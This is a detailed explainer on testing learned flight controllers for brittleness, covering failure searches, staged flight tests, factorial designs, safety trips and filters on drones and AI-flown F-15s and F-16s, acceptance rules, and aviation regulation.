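A search that finds no failures may have been too short. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the search found more near-collisions as its computing time increased, so a shorter search would have wrongly suggested that some situations were safe. If a tenfold increase in computing time finds nothing new, the result is more reassuring, especially if a different search method also finds nothing.

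When two search methods both find failures, the overlap between their results gives a rough estimate of how many remain. Suppose one finds 20 distinct failures, the other finds 15, and 5 appear in both lists. If the methods search independently and every failure is equally easy to find, the total is about 20 × 15 ÷ 5 = 60. The two methods have found 30 of these, so about 30 remain. Real search methods tend to find the same easy failures, so the true total is probably higher.

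A confirmed failure shows that a dangerous combination of disturbances exists, but not how abruptly performance falls as those disturbances get stronger. To measure that, the tester can scale all the disturbances down together, fly the agent many times at each strength with small random variations, and estimate the transition width, which is the range of strengths over which performance falls.

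## How staged test flights isolate the cause of a failure

A tester can repeat a simulated failure as often as necessary and change one detail at a time, but has much less freedom to do this with real flights. If a drone crashes on its first windy day outdoors, the cause may be the wind, a slow motor, a delayed radio message or a position signal that drifts near buildings. Test teams therefore use a build-up approach. They begin in the easiest conditions, make the test harder in small steps, and take each step only after the aircraft has met the criteria for the last one. Small steps limit the damage from a failure and narrow the search for its cause, because a problem that first appears at one step probably comes from something the step added.

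### From the simulator to open air

*A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) divides testing into four stages, each relying less on simulation than the one before.

| Stage | What is real | What the stage adds |
|---|---|---|
| Software in the loop | Flight software only | Starting point |
| Hardware in the loop | Software and onboard computers | Communication delays, sensor noise, actuator dynamics |
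| Controlled flight | The whole drone, behind nets or on a tether | Real aerodynamics, motors and sensors |
| Field flight | The drone and its surroundings | Wind, obstacles, people |

If a controller flies well at the software stage but oscillates on the real flight computer, the cause is probably a delay, noise or actuator lag that the first simulator left out. Real aerodynamics can't be the cause, because the aerodynamics are still simulated at this stage. Jiang and colleagues report that many commercial developers test only with real flights because they lack time, money or equipment. When one of their drones fails, any item in the table could be the cause.

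Teams can divide the flying stages further. *Aero-VPA* (2026) plans to start a learned drone controller on a tether in a netted arena and then let it fly freely, with a speed limit that rises from 1 to 3 to 5 m/s as the drone meets the criteria for each speed. The team then adds foam obstacles, deliberate pauses in the network's computation, and breaks in the radio link. Because the team chooses when each pause happens, it can check whether an error follows. The last flights are in sparse and then dense forest.

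Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the equal speed steps raise it unequally, ninefold from 1 to 3 m/s and nearly threefold from 3 to 5 m/s. None of these flights has taken place yet. In simulation, 22 to 43% of missions ended in a crash even with a safety layer switched on, so the controller has not qualified for its first real flight.

### What a new failure points to

A stage usually adds several things at once, so a new failure has a few possible causes. In *Layered Outer-Loop Control for Disturbance-Robust Multi-Waypoint UAV Arrival* (2026), a drone controller did well in a simple simulator but failed when the team moved it directly to a more demanding one. The new simulation was more sensitive to delay, to coupling between the drone's motions, and to the rules for deciding when the drone had arrived, which concern scoring as much as flying. The team removed the parts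 of the controller that did not transfer, and the rest became usable again. The remaining failures included drones that reached a waypoint but settled too slowly or drifted away from it.

A tester can check a suspected cause by adding it to the earlier stage, where the aircraft still flew well, and seeing whether the failure appears. When some of their real quadrotors bobbed up and down, Eschmann and colleagues delayed the velocity reading in their simulator and reproduced the bobbing. The tester can also remove the suspected cause from the later stage and see whether the failure disappears. If it passes both checks, it is very likely part of the cause, although another factor may have to be present too.

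A failure can also seem new because the earlier stage had too few flights to reveal it. If an agent fails in 5% of flights both in simulation and outdoors, there is a 36% chance that 20 simulated flights will all succeed. The tester may then blame the outdoor conditions for a weakness that also exists in simulation. Rerunning the failed flight's conditions many times in the simulator guards against this mistake.

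Comparisons between stages work best when the conditions match and the tester compares measurements as well as the outcome. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026), simulated and real cars performed the same rotation, but the simulator gave between 3.5 and 11 times the real car's peak sideways acceleration and only about a tenth of its peak roll. A pass-or-fail comparison would have missed this defect, which the team could see only by comparing the two sets of measurements.

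Sensing errors and control errors are hard to tell apart because sensing and control affect each other. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026) describes a fixed-wing drone trained to intercept other aircraft. A vision program draws a box around the target in the camera image, a filter uses the boxes to estimate the target's position and speed, and a neural network turns that estimate into throttle and control-surface commands. If the drone misses, the box may have been wrong or the network may have steered badly.

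The team used the same filter, with identical settings, in training, simulation and flight, which rules out the filter as a difference between them. A tester can then check the rest of the system without the vision program by flying the real drone against a virtual target whose position comes from a computer. If the drone hits virtual targets but misses real ones, the vision program is probably the cause. If it misses both, the cause is more likely to be the network or the simulated aerodynamics it trained with.

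*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to a hypothetical test called Have Leash, in which a learned agent brings a jet into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. The lead can be a computer simulation, which allows every approach to be identical; a ground simulator with a pilot in it, which adds human variation; or a real aircraft, which adds its wake and the risk of a collision.

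### When two harmless conditions are dangerous together

Changing one condition at a time can't reveal a failure that needs two conditions at once. The following success rates are an invented example.

| | No added delay | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| Calm air | 99% | 97% |
| Wind | 98% | 40% |

A tester who tries wind alone and then delay alone sees success rates of 98 and 97%. The wind costs one percentage point and the delay two, so the tester might expect about 96% with both. The real figure is 40%. The difference is the interaction:

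interaction = (both − wind alone) − (delay alone − neither) = (40 − 98) − (97 − 99) = −56 percentage points

The expected figure would be 94% instead of 96% on the log-odds scale used for curve fitting, so the choice of scale hardly matters here.

The saturation model suggests how this could happen. Wind moves the aircraft's resting point towards the edge of the recovery region, and delay makes its corrections overshoot. An overshoot that is harmless in calm air can then cross the edge in wind. Kim measured an interaction between friction and mass in the robot-arm tests described earlier.

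A factorial design finds interactions between conditions by testing every combination of their chosen levels. With two levels of each condition, two conditions need 4 combinations, five need 32 and ten need 1,024. At 20 flights per combination, testing five conditions this way takes 640 flights, while testing a baseline and each single change from it takes 120.

A factorial design gives more precise comparisons than changing one condition at a time, because every flight counts towards every comparison. With 100 flights and two conditions, the tester compares 50 windy flights with 50 calm ones. Changing one condition at a time splits the same 100 flights into three groups, so the tester compares only 33 windy flights with 33 calm ones. But averages can mislead when conditions interact. In the example, windy flights succeed 69% of the time overall, but that is not the success rate either with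 the delay or without it.

A fractional design reduces the number of combinations to fly. With five conditions, the tester can fly just the 16 combinations in which none, two or four conditions are at their harder level. These are enough to estimate the effect of each condition and each pair of conditions if interactions among three or more are negligible. That assumption is risky near an abrupt boundary, where a third condition may use up the remaining control authority.

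Few teams would fly a real aircraft in four harsh conditions at once, so the tester can do most of this work in simulation and then fly the pairs that look dangerous. Five flights per pair are usually enough to detect an interaction as strong as the one in the example. At least two of the five will fail 91% of the time if the success rate is 40%, but only about 1.5% of the time if it is 96%. Checking all ten pairs of five conditions this way takes 50 flights. The tester should also mix the order of the flights, because otherwise the effect of a warm afternoon or an ageing battery may be mistaken for the effect of whichever condition came last.

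### Tracing an oscillation in NASA's F-15

NASA's neural-network flights on a modified F-15 included a well-documented search for the cause of a failure. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes's *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* compares formation flights in a healthy aircraft, with a simulated fault, and with the same fault and an adapting network switched on. To simulate the fault, the flight computer froze the left stabilator, one of the two tail surfaces that provide most of the pitch and roll control, at its normal position or offset by 2 or 4 degrees. A pitch command then had half the expected pitching effect and also rolled the aircraft.

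Two pilots rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Both gave the healthy aircraft a 2 for fine tracking, the task of holding a precise position beside another aircraft. The table gives their ratings for the same task with the fault.

| Frozen position | Pilot A, fault only | Pilot A, with network | Pilot B, fault only | Pilot B, with network (pitch / roll) |
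|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 / 7 |
| 2 degrees off | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 / 7 |
| 4 degrees off | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 / 4 |

Pilot B's two ratings of 7 came from roll oscillations that appeared only with the network on. The largest offset caused no oscillations, so the size of the fault did not predict the failure. Once the aircraft had settled after each fault, all three versions handled almost identically in small manoeuvres. For this task, the flights were therefore closer to three repeats at one severity than to a test of three severities.

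Practice also affected the results. Pilot A's rating for the fault at the normal position improved from 5 to 3 between two flights on different dates, both with the network off. With the network on, the rating was also 3. If the team hadn't repeated the fault-only flight, it might have credited the network with the pilot's improvement.

To find the cause of the oscillation, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes fixed the network's weights (its adjustable parameters) at their values from the end of a flight in a simplified model of the aircraft, then changed one at a time. The weight that fed roll motion into the pitch command contributed most to the oscillation. Setting it to zero made the roll response look much more normal, but brought back some of the unwanted pitching that the weight had suppressed. Strengthening a different weight, in the roll network, restored the roll response with no apparent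 drawback. On the flight with the 4-degree offset, this roll weight had counteracted the pitch weight, which helps explain why that flight went well.

The network had not strengthened the roll weight on its own because the roll errors, even during the oscillation, were too small to trigger learning. The team had given it dead zones, ranges of error that trigger no learning, so that it would not keep adapting to trivial differences. They set the dead zones at 120% of the errors seen in fairly aggressive simulated manoeuvres.

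Burken, Hanson and colleagues, in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, found further causes. One of the network's inputs was closely correlated with the error signal it learned from, so that input's weight could grow quickly even when errors were small. A delay of 0.05 to 0.06 seconds between the network and the flight computer also produced errors that the network could not learn to remove, so the weight kept growing. This eventually caused oscillations and still more growth.

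The redesigned network had different inputs, one dead zone per axis, a new yaw controller, slower learning during aggressive manoeuvres, and weights that decayed over time. With the stabilator frozen at its normal position, the average fine-tracking rating was 4 without a network, 5 with the old one and 3 with the new one. When the aircraft banked from side to side, the largest roll-rate error was about 14 degrees per second without a network and 7 with the new one.

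Burken and colleagues caution that a definitive rating would need more data. The flights also don't show which of the five changes fixed the oscillation, because the team introduced them together. Testing every combination of the changes would have required 32 versions of the controller, though the team could have screened most of them in a simulator.

The old network had performed better with a different fault, the sudden loss of pitch stability that Bosworth describes in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*. Success with one fault was therefore a poor predictor of success with the other.

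### What each step of the F-16 programmes isolated

The programmes that gave learned agents control of F-16s also tested the agents in stages, but have published much less about the results. Most of the flights used the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School can program to imitate other aircraft. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme in 2019 with simulated dogfights. The ACE agents later trained in software simulation and then with real hardware in the loop.

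AI agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022. Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* describes 12 flights, shared with an Air Force Research Laboratory programme, in which every opponent was simulated. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) mentions some differences from simulation but no major problems. Since the opponents were still simulated, those differences probably came from the real aircraft, its systems or the air around it.

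DARPA skipped a planned intermediate stage with smaller aircraft and went straight to the X-62A, which saved a year or more but made any new failure harder to trace. However, engineers could replace one agent with another in minutes, which makes it practical to fly two agents on the same aircraft on the same day. If they behave differently at the same test point (a planned manoeuvre with its own success criteria), the difference most likely comes from the agents.

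Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the agents consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but that the simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe. The team added structural limits before the live flights, so any agent that had won by exceeding those limits would have needed different tactics.

In September 2023, the X-62A flew dogfights against piloted F-16s. It started with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to offensive ones, including nose-to-nose passes within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. This order let the team check how the agent behaved near a real aircraft before letting it attack one. The safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights, but the results are classified.

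The software kept changing as the tests became harder. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. Kohler gives 21 as the total number of flights, while Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that all 21 took place before the dogfights. Under either count, a difference in results between two flights could come from the new conditions or from the new software. Repeating a few fixed test points after each software change would help separate these two causes.

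ACE tested manoeuvring without sensing. The test pilot Gregory Search explains in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that the opponent sent its state directly to the agent, in fewer than 100 numbers. Radar or camera errors therefore could not have caused a poor manoeuvre, but the tests did not show whether the agent could fight using its own sensors.

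Have Remy (2025) focused on the move from simulation to flight, using agents designed to evade simulated missiles. Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents in simplified, randomized simulations, and the best advanced through three simulators of increasing fidelity. At least five then flew the X-62A in about six flights, according to the magazine Aerospace America. On one flight, an agent turned left by banking right and pushing the nose down, an outside turn that lifted the crew in their seats.

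The participants concluded that the agents had transferred successfully to the real aircraft. Some missiles were impossible to evade, so the participants did not judge the agents by how many they avoided. A fair success rate would count only the missiles that the aircraft could have evaded. Screening can also favour agents that suit the simulators, so comparing the finalists in flight would be more informative if a few lower-ranked agents were included.

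In the HAVE HEAT tests of April 2026, an infrared sensor tracked a live T-38 jet and fed its data to an agent, which flew the X-62A into an intercept position. Lockheed Martin (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights, and contrasts them with earlier tests that used simulated target data. If the agent had begun to miss, the sensor would have been an obvious possible cause. However, comparing HAVE HEAT with Have Remy does not completely isolate the sensor's effect, because the task also changed from evading a missile to intercepting an aircraft.

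Lockheed Martin does not give the number of attempts. If the 27 successes were the only attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. If another 13 attempts failed, the success rate was 68%.

HAVE HOLIDAYS ran in parallel. According to Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, it combined an agent from an outside developer, improved rules for keeping the aircraft within set limits, and new chips for processing sensor data. Testing them together was a sensible way to check whether they were compatible, but it made the source of a failure harder to identify, because any one of them or a combination could have caused it.

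In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced flights by AI-controlled F-16s from the VENOM programme. These are standard F-16s with an added control kit and unchanged core software, and the pilot can switch between human and AI control. Testing now depends less on the X-62A, the only aircraft of its kind. Flying one agent on both types at the same test points would show how much its performance depends on the aircraft, but DARPA has not reported such a comparison.

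These F-16 accounts show that learned agents can fly real fighters in demanding manoeuvres. None of them gives success rates at graded levels of severity, so they do not show how performance degrades as conditions worsen or at what severity the agents start to fail. They also report no loss of control, but this is hard to interpret because safety systems can end a trial long before the agent loses the aircraft.

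### How safety trips and filters change a test

A safety trip automatically takes control from the agent when the aircraft approaches a flight limit. The X-62A's system monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet. When it trips, it disconnects the agent, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, said that things still seem to be going badly for a moment after a trip and then slowly improve.

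The test limits lie within the aircraft's full capability. USAF Test Pilot School's *VISTA Software Enabled Control Overview*, written before the aircraft became the X-62A, describes an experimental envelope slightly smaller than that of an ordinary F-16, with load limits of +6.8 and −2.44 g. This margin gives the safety pilot room to recover, but the tests can't show how an agent would behave beyond those limits.

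Safety systems can also miss dangerous behaviour. Bowers and Thomas (2024), in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, analysed the hazards of flying learned agents on the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft that such agents first flew in July 2023. Its command limiters capped the size of each command but did not check combinations of commands or how commands changed over time. An agent could therefore have produced a growing oscillation with every command within its limit.

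The team could not easily change the speed and altitude limits of the XQ-58A's automatic cut-out, so it could test the cut-out only by flying to the real limits. With adjustable limits, the team could have set a temporary altitude floor thousands of feet higher and checked the cut-out there. Bowers and Thomas also found that the remote pilot had no direct indication of what the agent was doing, and that "autonomy mode" did not always mean that the agent was in control. Flight records have to show who or what was commanding the aircraft at each moment, or an evaluator may blame the agent for the remote pilot's error.

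Guardrails is a gentler alternative that adjusts unsafe commands without switching the agent off. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, first tried the method on quadrotors and then on the X-62A. Guardrails keeps predicting what would happen if the aircraft started a backup manoeuvre at that moment, in this case a level turn through 180 degrees. The smallest distance from any limit along the predicted path is the safety margin, which determines how much of the backup manoeuvre goes into the command:

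command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−β × margin)

Far from the limits, λ is close to zero and the pilot's command passes through almost unchanged. At zero margin, λ is 1 and the backup manoeuvre takes over completely. A larger β delays the intervention until the margin is smaller. When λ is 0.5, a pilot command of 3 g and a backup command of 1.2 g combine into a command of 2.1 g.

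The team flew 14 test points in five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. A human pilot supplied the commands and tried to exceed limits on load, altitude and position. In one test, the altitude limits were 18,700 and 22,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between them while the pilot tried to climb above and dive below them. For load limits, Guardrails capped the command at the limit. When the pilot commanded much more than the permitted 4 g, the measured load exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g.

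Singletary and colleagues' simplified model of the aircraft predicted no overshoot, and they attribute the small overshoots to the lag between a command and the aircraft's response. They nonetheless count all 14 test points as successes. If the test points were equally difficult, 14 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 19%. The tests also don't show how Guardrails would perform with a learned agent, which might switch between extreme commands faster than any human.

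With a filter of this kind, an agent may stay within its limits because it flies well or because the filter keeps correcting it. Recording λ throughout the flight distinguishes the two. If the filter intervenes 2% of the time in light wind and 60% in strong wind, the agent itself performs worse in strong wind, even though the success rate is still 100%.

### Counting flights that end in a trip

A safety trip ends a trial before the tester learns whether the agent would have recovered. Statisticians call such data censored because the tester knows only that the agent had not yet failed when the trip occurred. Takeovers by a safety pilot and automatic shutdowns by the agent itself have the same effect. Discarding these flights as incomplete removes the evidence of the agent's declining performance, because trips become more frequent as conditions get harder.

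The table gives invented results for 20 flights at each of four wind speeds. Here a failed flight is one that missed its course without causing a trip.

| Wind | Completed | Failed | Tripped | Success rate if trips are discarded | Possible success rate without trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s | 20 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 m/s | 17 | 1 | 2 | 94% | 85–95% |
| 12 m/s | 9 | 1 | 10 | 90% | 45–95% |
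| 14 m/s | 2 | 0 | 18 | 100% | 10–100% |

Discarding the tripped flights makes the agent seem to fly as well in 14 m/s wind as in 8 m/s wind. The last column gives the range that the data support. Its lower end counts every tripped flight as a failure, and its upper end assumes that every one would have succeeded. The share of flights completed without a trip falls to 50% at a wind speed of about 11.8 m/s, which is a useful transition point for an operator who will fly with the same trips. The transition point for loss of control may be at a higher wind speed, but these flights can't show where.

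When severity rises during each flight, the tester can apply the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers often use when some patients leave a study early. At each severity where a failure occurs, the method divides the flights that survive by those still under test, and then multiplies the results:

share surviving = product over all failure levels of (1 − failures ÷ flights still under test)

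Suppose ten drones fly in steadily rising wind. One fails at 12 m/s, four trip at 13 m/s and leave the test without counting as failures, one fails at 14 m/s, and four are still flying when the test ends at 15 m/s. The estimated share surviving is (1 − 1/10) × (1 − 1/5) = 72%.

That figure is probably too high. The method assumes that the tripped flights were no closer to failing than the others, but a trip happens because the aircraft is approaching a limit. Survival at 14 m/s would be 40% if all four tripped drones would have failed by that speed, and 80% if none would have. A tester should report this range alongside the 72%.

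Recording which limit caused each trip can narrow the range. A trip at an altitude floor during an otherwise steady descent gives little information about stability, but a trip during a growing oscillation probably prevented a loss of control. The tester can also load the aircraft's state from just before the trip into a simulator, turn off the simulated trip, and let the agent continue, with small variations in wind and timing. If the agent recovers in nearly every replay, the limit may be stricter than necessary. If it usually loses control, the tester has good reason to count the trip as a failure, as long as the simulator has matched real flights close to that limit.

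## Which test programme would detect brittleness before deployment

An agent is brittle if its performance collapses just beyond the conditions in which it has flown well. No single method described so far detects this reliably. Varying one condition at a time misses failures that occur only when two conditions combine, a search for failures does not measure how often they occur, and a safety trip can end a test flight before the agent fails. A programme that combines these methods should run the cheap tests first and use their results to choose the expensive ones.

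### The steps in order

The team freezes the agent's parameters before the first sweep, so that every result describes the same agent.

| Step | Input | Output | Result that stops the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare the operating envelope | Planned routes, aircraft limits, training ranges | A limit for each condition, a definition of failure, an acceptance rule | A limit that the aircraft cannot physically meet |
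| Sweep each condition | Frozen agent, simulator | A degradation curve and transition point for each condition | A transition point too close to the declared limit |
| Test pairs of conditions | The same conditions, two at a time | A list of dangerous combinations | A pair that fails inside the envelope |
| Search for failures | A model of likely disturbances, a perturbation budget | Distinct failures, with estimated probabilities | A likely failure inside the envelope, or a collapse within the budget |
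| Replay on hardware | Saved failures and near misses | A list of the failures that recur on the real flight computer and motors | Hardware and simulator that disagree |
| Fly staged tests | Test points in order of difficulty | Real measurements to compare with simulated ones | A failure that nobody can explain |
| Test held-back conditions | Conditions chosen by an independent evaluator | Results that the developers could not prepare for | A result that breaks the acceptance rule |

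The envelope should also state what the drone does when conditions exceed the limit, such as landing at the nearest safe site. That response needs its own tests, because if the wind passes the limit while the drone is over a river, the drone has to keep flying in the stronger wind until it reaches land.

Each sweep continues past the declared limit until most flights fail. Al Tasim and Sun's wind tests ended before that point. In simulation there is seldom a good reason to stop so early.

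When a result stops the programme, the team can retrain the agent or narrow the envelope. Narrowing is often better because it lets the company keep all its existing results. For example, if the drone fails in a 12 m/s wind with a full payload, the company can limit loaded flights to 9 m/s. Retraining produces a different agent, which the team has to test again, starting with the sweeps. If the fault is in the simulator, the team has to correct it and repeat the simulated steps.

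### An acceptance rule for a delivery drone

Suppose a company declares a delivery drone for winds of up to 12 m/s. All the figures in this example are illustrative. A flight fails if the drone crashes, leaves its flight corridor or triggers a safety trip. The company accepts an agent only if it meets three requirements:

- It completes at least 300 flights at 12 m/s without a failure, which puts its failure rate there below about 1% at 95% confidence.
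- The lower end of the 95% interval for its transition point is at least 15 m/s.
- It does not collapse when an adversary shifts its reported position by up to 3 metres along each horizontal axis, for as long as the adversary likes.

For the last requirement, the company trains an adversary against the frozen agent, then runs 200 flights, all at 12 m/s, at each quarter of the adversary's budget. It counts fewer than 189 successes at any level as a collapse, because 189 successes put the lower end of the confidence interval just above 90%.

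The company also gives each agent an average score out of 100 for accuracy and punctuality in winds of up to 12 m/s. Two agents reach the pass mark of 90.

| Test | Requirement | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 90 | 96 | 92 |
| Failures in 300 flights at 12 m/s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Transition point (95% interval) | Lower end at least 15 m/s | 13.8 m/s (13.7 to 13.9) | 16.0 m/s (15.9 to 16.1) |
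| Fewest successes in 200 flights under attack | 189 | 52 | 193 |

Agent A has the better average score and a perfect record at the declared limit, but the sweep of 100 flights at each wind speed shows why it fails the rule.

| Successes at | 13 m/s | 14 m/s | 15 m/s | 16 m/s | 17 m/s | 18 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 96 | 31 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent B | 100 | 98 | 88 | 50 | 12 | 2 |

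The difference matters because the actual wind can differ from the forecast. Suppose that on days with a forecast of 12 m/s, the actual wind varies from flight to flight with a standard deviation of 1 m/s. Agent A would then fail on about 1 flight in 20, and agent B on about 1 in 400.

The rule requires only some distance between the declared limit and the drop, not a gradual decline. Both agents decline steeply, with transition widths of about 1.1 and 2.2 m/s. An agent with a width of 5 m/s would need a transition point of about 17 m/s to bring its failure rate at 12 m/s down to 1%, so a gradual decline is safe only if it starts at a high enough speed.

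The company also has to decide in advance how many attempts it will allow. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 flights without a failure. If the company tests ten versions of this agent, with changes that do not help, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass. Allowing one failure would require about 475 flights to support the same claim.

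Few companies could wait for 300 real flights in a steady 12 m/s wind, so most of these trials have to be simulated. Thirty real flights without a failure would only rule out failure rates above about 10%. Those flights are mainly useful for checking whether control use, tracking error and recovery time match the simulator's predictions.

### Conditions the developers have not seen

Developers fix the failures that tests reveal. This improves the agent but makes the same tests a worse guide to how it will handle unfamiliar conditions. An independent evaluator should therefore withhold some test conditions from the developers until the end.

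The tests need unfamiliar kinds of condition as well as new values of familiar ones. Marquis and Farhood's plain network coped with rudders stuck at positions absent from its training, but strayed far off course when the rudder fluttered. For the delivery drone, the evaluator might hold back a swinging payload, a chipped propeller, and a position signal that drifts slowly in one direction. The declared envelope must still cover these conditions, at least in general terms, or the company can fairly object that it never claimed the drone could fly in them.

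A held-back condition loses most of its value once developers know the result. Even if they see only a score, they can use it to choose between versions. If 20 versions all have a true success rate of 90% and each flies 100 held-back tests, the best is likely to score about 95 or 96% by luck. The evaluator can keep a larger pool of conditions, use a few for each release, and replace those that the developers have seen.

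DARPA uses a similar safeguard in a programme to speed up flight testing. According to DARPA's *Cyber Physical Systems Executing in Real Time (CyPhER) Forge* (2026), competing teams will build digital twins, fast models of an aircraft that learn from its test flights. DARPA will score the twins' predictions against flight data the teams have not seen, or against simulated data. It will also score how well each twin estimates its own uncertainty, then provide more held-back data and check whether the predictions improve.

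### Retesting after a change

After any change to the agent's parameters, the team should repeat the sweeps, pair tests, searches and trials at the declared limit. These are mostly simulations, so repeating them takes little effort. The team should also replay the flights that the old version completed, with the same disturbances, and check whether the new version fails any of them. Five new failures in 1,000 flights may be tolerable if they are unrelated marginal cases, but if all five happen while landing in a tailwind, the update has probably introduced a specific fault.

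The team does not have to repeat every real flight for a new agent. A flight test provides evidence about both the agent and the simulator, and the evidence about the simulator remains useful if the aircraft has not changed. A short, fixed set of test points can show whether the simulator also predicts the new agent's behaviour. If it does not, the team has to restart the longer flight programme.

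Changes elsewhere in the aircraft can matter as much as retraining. A new battery may reduce the available thrust, and a software update to the flight computer may add 20 milliseconds of delay. After either change, the team has to repeat the sweep for the affected variable and every pair test that includes that variable. A change to the inner-loop controller can affect all the results, because the agent's commands may produce different motion.

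### What to monitor in service

A long safe record is weak evidence of safety in conditions that the drones rarely meet. If a fleet completes 10,000 deliveries without a crash, its average crash rate is probably below 0.03%. But if only 50 of those flights were in winds above 11 m/s, the crash rate in such winds could still be as high as 6%. The operator should record the wind, payload and battery charge on every flight and count flights separately for each part of the flight envelope.

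The measurements that give early warning in tests are also useful in service. They include control use, recovery time after gusts, the average error of the worst tenth of flights, and the number of safety trips. The operator can compare each with its value in testing under the same conditions. For example, suppose the operator expects two trips per 1,000 flights based on the tests. Seven or more would occur by chance in fewer than one in 200 sets of 1,000 flights, so seven would justify an investigation even if no drone had crashed.

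Monitoring alone is not enough to protect against an abrupt failure, because the agent may lose control before any measurement crosses its alarm level. The drone also needs a fixed rule that makes it land or turn back when the measured wind reaches the declared limit. Every drone in the fleet runs the same agent, so one confirmed loss of control inside the envelope is a reason to restrict the whole fleet until the operator finds the cause.

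### What regulators and standards ask for

European guidance covers much of this programme. In a September 2026 summary for Asian and Pacific regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) said it expects evidence that an AI system works safely and reliably within its "declared operational domain", including robustness tests, performance monitoring and control over changes. It suggested that authorities ask what the system should not be used for, whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how the operator will detect declining performance after deployment.

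A developer could answer all these questions without knowing where the agent fails. Edge cases may lie just inside the declared limit, where agent A flew perfectly. A sweep to failure is a stricter test, because it measures the margin beyond the limit.

The European guidance for learned flight agents is also very new. EASA's AI levels run from 0, for AI that only processes information, to 3, for systems that operate with little or no human intervention in real time. A drone that delivers parcels without a pilot watching would probably be Level 3. The second issue of EASA's concept paper, published in March 2024, covered only Levels 1 and 2. EASA (2026) proposed a third issue in June that adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning, and took comments until 12 August.

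Binding requirements are still being developed. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the comment period had closed in March, that EASA had yet to respond to the comments, and that a second proposal would follow. Meanwhile, EASA has used its earlier concept papers in certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular product.

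*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA sets objectives but does not specify the tools and processes for meeting them, which leaves many practical choices to developers. An acceptance rule like the one above is one way to turn "robust" into a requirement that a controller can fail in testing.

An industry standard may supply part of the process. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes joint guidelines for developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025, and the committee then aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. The draft is a process standard, so it deals mainly with how developers should build and verify a system. EUROCAE has scheduled a separate analysis of the standard's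 gaps in reinforcement learning for June 2027.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. It distinguishes learned AI, whose parameters stay fixed in service, from learning AI, which keeps changing. This distinction fits the retesting rule above, since test results for a frozen agent apply only while it stays frozen. The roadmap also favours introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses. It is a plan for developing assurance methods and does not set pass marks for robustness.

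Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that certification already requires engineers to show how software behaves with failed equipment, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data. For machine learning, they also have to establish the model's limits and identify where confidence in it decreases. This nearly requires them to find the point at which a controller starts to fail, but it doesn't specify how to measure that point or how much margin to leave before it.

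The US Defense Department has a separate policy for autonomous weapon systems, including those that use AI, called Directive 3000.09 (National Academies, *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems*, 2023). The 2023 version requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area, it must stop or ask its operator for further instructions. If the system is changed after operational testing, the directive calls for regression tests to check that its critical safety features still work.

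The directive therefore covers adaptive opponents and behaviour beyond set limits more directly than EASA's summary does. But it applies to weapons, so a delivery drone would not have to meet it.

### What DARPA's AIR programme plans to test

DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme may provide the best evidence yet on how learned agents perform in difficult combat conditions. It uses the VENOM programme's modified F-16s and focuses on combat beyond visual range. DARPA's *AIR* lists problems that earlier research avoided, including real sensors, larger engagements, changing conditions, deception, and uncertainty about the enemy and the agent's own aircraft. Search adds concept drift, in which the relationships an agent learned in training gradually stop holding.

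The flights will become harder in stages. According to Aerospace America, agents will start with dogfights and then fight a single opponent at increasing distances, first within visual range and then beyond it. They will then fight two against two and four against four. At some point the agents will also face electronic warfare and simulated missiles. They will have to use the same sensors as ordinary F-16s.

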